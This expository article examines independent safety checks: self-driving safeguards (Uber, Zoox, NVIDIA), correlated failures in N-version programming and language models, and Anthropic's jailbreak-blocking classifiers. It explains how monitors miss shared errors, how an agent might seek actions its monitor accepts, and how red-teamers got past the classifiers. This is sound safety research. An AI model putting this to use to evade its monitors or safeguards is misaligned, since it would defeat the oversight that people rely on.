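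With City Safety off, the employee in the driver's seat was the only independent check on the software. She could see the road without relying on the software's classification of objects, and she could override the software at any moment. Yet she had been streaming a video on her phone, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to react, and gave the employee's distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

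It also held Uber responsible for relying on her in this way. Studies consistently find that people supervise machines badly and miss more failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. A human monitor like her is independent of the software's faults, but her attention depends on its reliability, because each uneventful trip makes watching seem unnecessary.

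Uber had made the problem worse. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second employee who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver so that it could run more cars, which meant she sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet. A camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had found ways to run both systems together. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. Each car again had two employees, and a new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than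 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is a much easier test than a 45 mph road at night.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

The car industry has a formal method for judging the value of a second system. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control it. Requirements below A are graded "QM", for quality management, and need only ordinary development practice.

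Meeting level D is expensive, and for a large neural network it may be impossible. The standard therefore allows decomposition. If two elements can each satisfy a requirement on their own, the developer may assign them lower levels, provided that they are sufficiently independent. A level D requirement can become

- D for one element and QM for the other,
- C for one and A for the other, or
- B for both.

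The developer has to analyse common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and cascades, in which the failure of one element causes the other to fail. If this analysis does not establish independence, both elements must meet the original level. Either way, testing of the combined system and the targets for random hardware faults stay at the original level.

For a car with a learned driving model, the first split is more attractive. It assigns QM to the model and D to a simple emergency braking system, much as Simplex puts the burden of proof on the monitor and backup. But anything the two share, such as a camera or the brake controller, must then meet level D too. Splitting the requirement into B and B would require substantial evidence for both halves, including the learned model, for which evidence is hardest to obtain, even though this split looks like less work.

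Decomposition would not have solved the problem in Tempe, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and Uber's system did what its designers had programmed it to do. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately.

### Zoox's collision checker

Zoox runs robotaxis that have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over. The main software locates the car, detects objects, predicts how they will move, plans a path and follows it. In its safety case, Zoox (2026) describes an additional layer that checks the planned path "using its own perception and algorithms" and intervenes if the path is unsafe. This layer therefore does not depend on the main system's list of objects, which was the weak point in Tempe.

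The safety case does not specify whether the two systems share sensors, computers or training data. A Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), describes the Collision Avoidance System as running in parallel with the main AI and taking raw data from the vehicle's sensors. This suggests that the two systems share many sensors, and processing the data separately does not help if dirt or glare has spoiled it. According to the advertisement, the Collision Avoidance System also combines interpretable geometric algorithms with deep learning, and has to work within tight limits on computing power. The deep learning part may have been trained on the same recordings as the main system.

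All of this is Zoox's own description. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the safety case reflects the company's methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. Zoox also has not published the accident rate it calculates for its fleet, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026).

In July 2026, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. The recall notice from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The collision checker did not keep the car out either. It may have worked as designed, because a system that looks for solid obstacles in the car's path may have no rule about smoke. In that case, the main system and its checker would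 have had the same gap in their specifications.

An earlier recall involved a different kind of parallel system, one that detects collisions. A Zoox vehicle that had stopped or was barely moving could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox said the risk did not arise at higher speeds because the software was very unlikely to lose track of someone then, and because a separate system would detect the impact and notify remote staff if a collision had put the person there. Since that system responds only after an impact, it can limit further harm but not prevent the collision.

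### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

NVIDIA sells driving software to carmakers, beginning with the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A learned "end-to-end" model does the ordinary driving, turning sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-built stages. What NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack" runs alongside it to add redundancy and guardrails. In the CLA, the combination assists a human driver, who must keep supervising it. The system therefore nominally has two monitors, the safety stack and the driver, but as in Tempe, the driver may come to trust the software too much.

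NVIDIA makes a broader claim for DRIVE Hyperion, its platform of sensors and computers, which it says helps eliminate single points of failure. It cites redundant computers in case one processing element fails, a mix of cameras, radar and lidar, and the pairing of AI with the classical stack. For the CLA, NVIDIA claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution.

These claims are weaker evidence of independence than they appear. Each of the redundant computers could run both stacks. Different kinds of sensors help most if the classical stack can detect an obstacle without the sensor that misled the learned model, and NVIDIA's launch announcement does not explain which sensors each stack uses. A conventional planner may also get its picture of the road from a neural network, in which case only the last stage of the stack is classical.

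| Second system | Sensors | Computers | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's City Safety in Uber's cars | Its own radar and camera | Volvo's own control module | Not stated; another company built it |
| Zoox's collision checker | The vehicle's sensor suite, probably shared | Not stated in the safety case | Not stated in the safety case; uses some deep learning |
| NVIDIA's classical stack | Several types; the division between stacks is not stated in the launch announcement | Redundant; the division is not stated there either | Not stated there |

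On this limited evidence, City Safety, the safeguard that Uber switched off in 2018, was more clearly separate from the driving system than either newer design is. It was also much less capable, since it only had to recognise an imminent collision while a person drove. All three systems act through the car's brakes.

Building a second stack takes a lot of work. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the project with Mercedes-Benz involved several thousand people, though that figure covers the whole system and not just its safeguards.

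### When a better driver weakens its monitor

A developer with a separate monitor might hope to test the two parts separately. If the driving system creates a dangerous situation H times per kilometre and the monitor prevents a share c of the resulting crashes, the vehicle crashes at the rate

H(1 − c).

The share c is called the monitor's coverage. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found that it is not valid for engineers to keep the old value of c after retraining the driving system, measure only the new H and multiply again.

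The experimenters trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and saved five versions of it during training. The monitor, which was the same for all five, was a conventional program that used lidar, which the network did not, to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The experimenters first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the trip with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This showed whether the monitor could have prevented that crash, but it also meant that the monitor could never cause a crash.

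The clearest results came from the scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| Version of the driving network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage of the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least trained) | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 (most trained) | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

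Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, version 5 with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre, compared with the 0.107 predicted by assuming that the monitor's coverage was the same as on version 2.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a driving system creates 80 easy hazards, of which the monitor handles 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it handles 20%. Coverage is 76%, and 24 hazards end in a crash. Training then removes 60 of the easy hazards. Coverage falls to 55%, but the vehicle is safer because only 18 crashes remain. Now suppose the same training also makes the car drive more boldly, which raises the number of hard hazards from 20 to 30. The system still creates half as many hazards as it did before training, but 26 of them end in a crash. Lower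 coverage alone therefore doesn't show that the vehicle has become less safe. That happens only if training adds hazards that the monitor handles badly.

The monitor's failure rate was an average over the hazards that the driving system produced, so it changed when the driving system did. This problem differs from a common-cause failure because the monitor had its own sensor and method, and no single fault disabled both it and the driving system. A Simplex proof avoids the problem because it holds whatever the main controller does. On a street, the monitor has to recognise other road users from imperfect data, so developers usually have to rely on measured coverage instead.

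The numbers do not transfer to real cars, because even the best version crashed about once every two to three kilometres without the monitor, and the monitor was basic. The experiment also covered only one course of training, so it cannot show how often the effect occurs. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists, and conclude that developers must reassess the driving system and monitor together after every change to the learned part.

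More recent work has not settled the question. The 2026 tests of Synergistic Simplex made the driving system fail in only one prescribed way, by missing an obstacle, so they could not show how retraining changes the mix of hazards. Zoox comes closer to what the 2022 study recommends, because it recalculates the combined risk of software, vehicle and operations before every safety-relevant release. It also tests the robotaxi on a separate set of rare emergencies, in which it must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. This should help reveal a loss of coverage, provided the tests include the new kinds of hazard. Road experience alone would reveal it slowly, because Zoox had driven only about 3 million miles by August 2026.

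### Braking for nothing

The main drawback of a second system is false braking, which Uber gave as the reason for its one-second delay. In March 2025, Zoox recalled software because it could brake too hard unnecessarily, sometimes after wrongly predicting a collision. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) reports that the recall followed two incidents. In its investigation of the company, NHTSA counted four collisions to which the vehicles had contributed. All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox had already corrected the software on its vehicles by November 2024. The recall covers the driving software as a whole, so the problem cannot be attributed to the collision checker in particular.

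Designers would need a rate of false braking per mile, which these figures do not give. Even a moderate rate could matter, because a car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind. Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. NTSB does not attribute these collisions to needless braking, but they show how often other drivers fail to stop behind these cars.

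The monitor in the CARLA experiment raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's time steps. At ten steps per second, that is 144 to 360 false alarms per hour. Several of these may belong to one event, but no passenger would accept a car that braked anywhere near that often.

Whether a monitor is worth having depends on how these costs compare with its benefits. Let F be the number of false stops per mile and r the probability that one of them causes a crash. With H now also measured per mile, the monitor prevents more crashes than it causes if

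cH > rF.

Suppose the driving system creates one real emergency in 100,000 miles, the monitor prevents 60% of the resulting crashes, and 1 false stop in 50 leads to a collision. The monitor can then make up to 30 false stops in 100,000 miles, or about one every 3,300 miles, before it causes more crashes than it prevents. If the driving system improves until it creates a tenth as many emergencies, and the monitor prevents only 40% of the crashes, the limit becomes one false stop every 50,000 miles. The real limits are looser, because hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph does far more harm than most rear-end collisions. Still, a monitor that was good enough for an early prototype may have to make far fewer false stops as the driving system improves, or the developer will be tempted to restrict it as Uber did.

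## Do separately built systems fail separately? Program versions and language models

Systems built by different people can still fail on the same occasions. In the 1980s, researchers had many people write the same program separately and found that the programs failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance. A 2025 comparison of several hundred language models found that they also tend to make the same mistakes. A second complex system can therefore be a much weaker monitor than its own error rate suggests. Engineers often assume that separately built systems will fail on different occasions. Plants rely on this assumption when they buy control and shutdown equipment from two suppliers, as do carmakers when they develop a second driving stack.

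### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voter accepts the majority's output. Engineers were already using pairs of such programs by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results.

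Some advocates assumed the versions would fail independently and concluded that each could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used a small anti-missile problem from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

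Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version. They could consult any reference book but not one another. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out mistakes that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated represented about twenty years of use, and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth program that they had good reason to trust.

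Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To find out how many coincidences to expect by chance, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the versions. If they fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

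P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar formula gives P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails, so two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures were independent, this would happen on about 126 of a million inputs. The observed number was ten times as high, more than 100 standard deviations above expectation. Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence at the 99% level.

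In the same counts, one version failed an average of 702 times per million inputs, and two versions picked at random failed together about 13 times. A second version therefore covered about 98% of the first one's failures. If the versions had failed independently, however, two would have failed together only 0.36 times per million inputs.

Some pairs shared far more of their failures than the average pair. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, from California, both failed on all of them. Neither would have caught any of version 7's failures if used as a check on it, so β in the formula for shared failures would be 1.

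### What the programmers got wrong

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but they checked only for an angle of zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too.

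Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Versions could also fail together when different mistakes in unrelated parts of the code happened to affect the same inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

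Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered nearly five years after their first paper, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length.

Critics complained that the students had worked casually and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. More testing might not have helped much. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson (1988) found that extensive testing was unlikely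 to reveal the faults that made programs fail together. This may be because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The critics also cited a newer UCLA study of six programs, each written in a different programming language. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But the study counted identical faults rather than coinciding failures, and its published papers do not report a test of independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

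Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions produce similar errors, since otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which gives no result has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but it is less convincing where a safe state exists, as on the Swedish railway, because disagreement alone can trigger that state. The distinction made no difference in their experiment, because a recount that voted on each of the 241 outputs separately gave the same results.

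The best answer to the critics is a replication by a NASA team that included one of them, John Kelly. The team tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Voting still helped considerably in both experiments. In the replication, a single program failed on average on 0.6% of inputs, and a majority vote of three failed on 0.02%. In the original experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%.

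Neither experiment settles how professional programmers would do on a large system. All the university studies used students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They said that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they did not say the technique was useless.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

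Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They defined θ(x) as the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on input x. θ in effect measures difficulty. It is zero for an input that every version handles correctly and high for one that most versions get wrong.

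Pick two versions at random. On a particular input x, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs, with E for the average, one version fails with probability E[θ] and two fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

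Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. One version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 1,000,000. A failure of the first version is evidence that the input is one of the hard ones, so it raises the second version's chance of failing from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

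Both versions in this example are right 99.9% of the time, yet their failures are strongly linked, so rare failures are not evidence of independence.

Adding more versions helps less than one would hope. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, each version fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the designer wants a majority vote to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the designer needs seventeen when inputs differ realistically in difficulty. Voting can even increase the chance of failure on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three randomly chosen versions gets it wrong 65% of the time.

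A safety monitor can usually trigger the safe state without a vote, because either of two channels is enough to do so. Adding a channel therefore cannot increase the number of missed dangers, but the new channel adds its own false interventions.

### Making the methods different

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that both versions come from the same pool of programmers using the same methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that developers deliberately build in different ways, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and versions from methods A and B fail together with probability

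E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that in the example above, method B also fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of inputs. If only half of those inputs are also hard for A, the two versions fail together once in 20,000 inputs instead of once in 10,000. If none of them are hard for A, the two versions never fail together, which is better than independence.

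It is hard to know in advance which of these cases applies. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. It was negative in another experiment, but they call that case rather contrived. They also warn against choosing a second method just because it is different. If B's programs are much worse overall, they may fail on A's hard inputs more often than a second program from A would.

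Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340, but did not rely on it for certification. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Separating teams to avoid shared programming errors can therefore make errors in their shared specification harder to find.

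The models describe averages over many possible programs, so they cannot predict how well two particular programs will work together. In Knight and Leveson's data, some groups of three versions were less reliable than some single versions. A developer therefore has to test the actual pair, which becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. To have 99% confidence that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 46,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently at the reliability required of life-critical software.

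### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around part of this problem for systems with one complex and one very simple channel. Littlewood had encountered the problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. A second, hard-wired system does much less and does not depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor.

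It was at least plausible that the second system had no faults, which nobody could credibly claim of the main system. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no design fault that could ever cause a critical failure, even if it is incorrect in other details.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is *not* perfect. A demand can defeat the whole system only if A fails on it and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. Then

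P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B is already either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, and a hard demand that makes A more likely to fail doesn't change that.

This argument favours a simple, verified monitor over a second complex one. If both channels are complex, the designer needs to know how often they fail together. By the rule above, the designer would have to test the pair on about 460,000 demands without a failure to support the same claim of 1 in 100,000. For a simple monitor, much of the evidence can instead come from a formal proof and a close examination of the design. Retraining the complex component also leaves p_B unchanged, unlike the monitor's coverage in the CARLA driving experiment. If an attacker finds inputs on which A always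 fails, p_A rises to 1, but the system's probability of failure still cannot exceed p_B.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same doubt may apply to both. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers understood the danger well, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, or badly, with p_A = 0.0019 and p_B = 0.019. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is about 1 in 55,000, nearly twice the 1 in 100,000 that comes from multiplying the averages. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this with only three estimates.

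The method also requires a monitor that could plausibly be perfect. A database's permission check or the relay logic that closes a valve might qualify, but a pedestrian detector or a language model does not. With either of those as the monitor, p_B is practically 1, so the bound reduces to p_A, as if there were no monitor. The monitor may still be useful, but showing that requires measuring how often it fails together with the component.

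### Shared errors among language models

Cost was always one of the main objections to N-version programming, since each extra version requires another team. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. A second model can also review the first model's work cheaply. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

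Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI platform Hugging Face and Stanford University's HELM. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
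| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that agreed more than expected | 100% | 97.5% |

Some of the overlap obviously comes from one model being based on another. Two of Meta's Llama models related in this way gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99.8% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

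They then estimated that agreement was higher when both models had the same developer, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. It was also about 8 points higher on Hugging Face, where this information was available, when both had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models agreed more too. On HELM, the estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors, and two that are both one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. Choosing a more accurate model as a checker may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

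Random guessing is a low baseline, however. Exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer, which two people who had never met might both choose. If two models chose it, that would show the question was hard in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, but not that the models had learned the mistake from the same source. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions. Two models that both gave the right answer to such a question would be counted as sharing an error, which would inflate the figure most for the most accurate models.

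In another test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a model chosen at random from the 20, about 20% got none. The models' judgements were not independent, and a firm that used several of them as successive checks on a decision would have the same problem.

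Generating several answers from one model is unlikely to solve the problem of shared failures. Wu and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it was trained on, and that changing the prompt or the randomness of the output did not restore the variety.

### When one model judges another

Shared errors bias the grades that one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others on HELM, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

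According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Goel and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with a different measure. This measure accounts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

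Suppose a developer uses one model to check another's answers. The first model gets 10% of questions wrong, and the second gets half of those wrong too. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the second model confirms wrong answers on 3% of all questions, and comparing the two misses 30% of the first model's errors. If they agreed only at the chance level of one third, the comparison would miss about a sixth. A checker from another company is still worth having, but it gives less protection than its own accuracy would suggest. A classifier built from the same model family as the model it screens may share even more of that model's errors.

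These figures do not measure how often a monitor would miss a safety violation. The useful quantity is how often the monitor is wrong when the agent is wrong. The figures instead measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. A monitor usually makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow a command, so two models that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer.

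A monitor's task also differs from an exam. The monitor reviews an action that the agent has proposed, and the developer can give the two different instructions and information, which is a form of Littlewood and Miller's deliberate diversity. Their errors could therefore overlap less than in the exam results. They could also overlap more if the agent searches for actions that the monitor will accept, which multiple-choice questions do not test. The models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier. The link between accuracy and shared errors gives some reason to expect more overlap among newer models, but that is an extrapolation.

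A developer can measure the overlap more directly by testing the monitor on violations that the agent has committed. Suppose the agent commits one violation in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor misses 5% of the violations in a standard test set. If the monitor missed the agent's own violations at the same rate, one violation in 20,000 tasks would go undetected. But if the agent mostly commits violations that it does not recognise, and these are also hard for the monitor to detect, the monitor might miss 40% of them, and one violation in 2,500 tasks would go undetected. Collecting enough violations for this test is slow if the agent rarely commits them.

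## Classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making chemical weapons. Like any trained-in rule, a refusal depends on the network it limits, so a prompt that misleads the network about the user's intent can stop it from refusing. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak.

Some companies add a classifier, a model trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed, and block what it flags. The classifier does not have to carry out the user's instructions, so a jailbreak that works on the main model does not automatically work on the classifier. But both are language models, often from the same company, and such models tend to make the same mistakes. Only experiments can show how much protection the classifier adds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two rounds of such experiments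 in 2025 and 2026.

### Written rules and two classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, and could not tell wrong answers from right ones.

Their method starts from a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list covers obtaining, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry, medicines and cleaning products. It also includes crimes that do not involve chemical weapons, since the classifiers have only one job. Developers turn the list into a classifier as follows:

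1. A language model without safety training writes requests on every topic, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and rephrases the examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add harmless text from contractors and train a language model to tell the two kinds apart.

Including the harmless topics improved detection by more than 40%, because the classifier learned from them how to distinguish harmless from harmful content.

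The input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers. The output classifier checks the reply as the main model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let z_t be its score after t tokens, and let σ be the function that converts a score into a probability. The classifier's estimate that the whole reply will be harmful is the highest value so far,

p_t = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t)),

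and the system stops the reply once p_t exceeds a threshold. The safe state is thus a refused request or an unfinished answer. Sharma and colleagues had a more accurate type of output classifier, but they chose this one because it is easier to run while the user is already reading the reply.

### How well the classifiers worked

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to find a single method that made the model answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports described such a method, even when an answer counted if it had only half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

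Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Trained refusals stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked on an unguarded model. The input classifier stopped six in seven of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what remained. These figures come from deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, and a model may refuse a plain harmful request far more reliably.

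An improved version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and was trained on many more harmless examples. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 generated attacks, some of them unlike anything in the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that the main model failed to refuse. That 5% is the probability that the monitor fails given that the component has failed, but it holds only for this set of attacks. In a further check, the output classifier stopped 1.17% of attacks only after harmful information had appeared in the reply.

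The classifiers added refusals in about 19 of 5,000 real conversations (0.38%). Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also raised computing costs by an estimated 23.7%. Nearly all of the added cost came from reading prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens, compared with about 600 for replies.

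Chemists and chemistry students encounter mistaken refusals and blocks at a higher rate than this average. In a set of harmless chemistry conversations, the main model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

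The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them after the first successful attack. Still, a good record can end quickly. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but a milder version of the same design failed within a week once more people tried.

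The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks when Anthropic announced the method. In his view, a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues have a partial answer in a simple model of a project with many steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that an unguarded AI gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers, the novice gets a full answer 60% of the time and half an answer, with a 50% chance of success, otherwise. The chance per step is then

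0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing the project falls by a factor of (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or roughly 36,000. If the steps are independent, partial jailbreaks therefore seem to matter little for long projects. That assumption failed for program versions, and it is doubtful here because an attacker who fails at one step can ask again in another way, and a jailbreak that works at one step may well work at the next. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration. Willison's objection is strongest where a few answers would be enough to cause harm.

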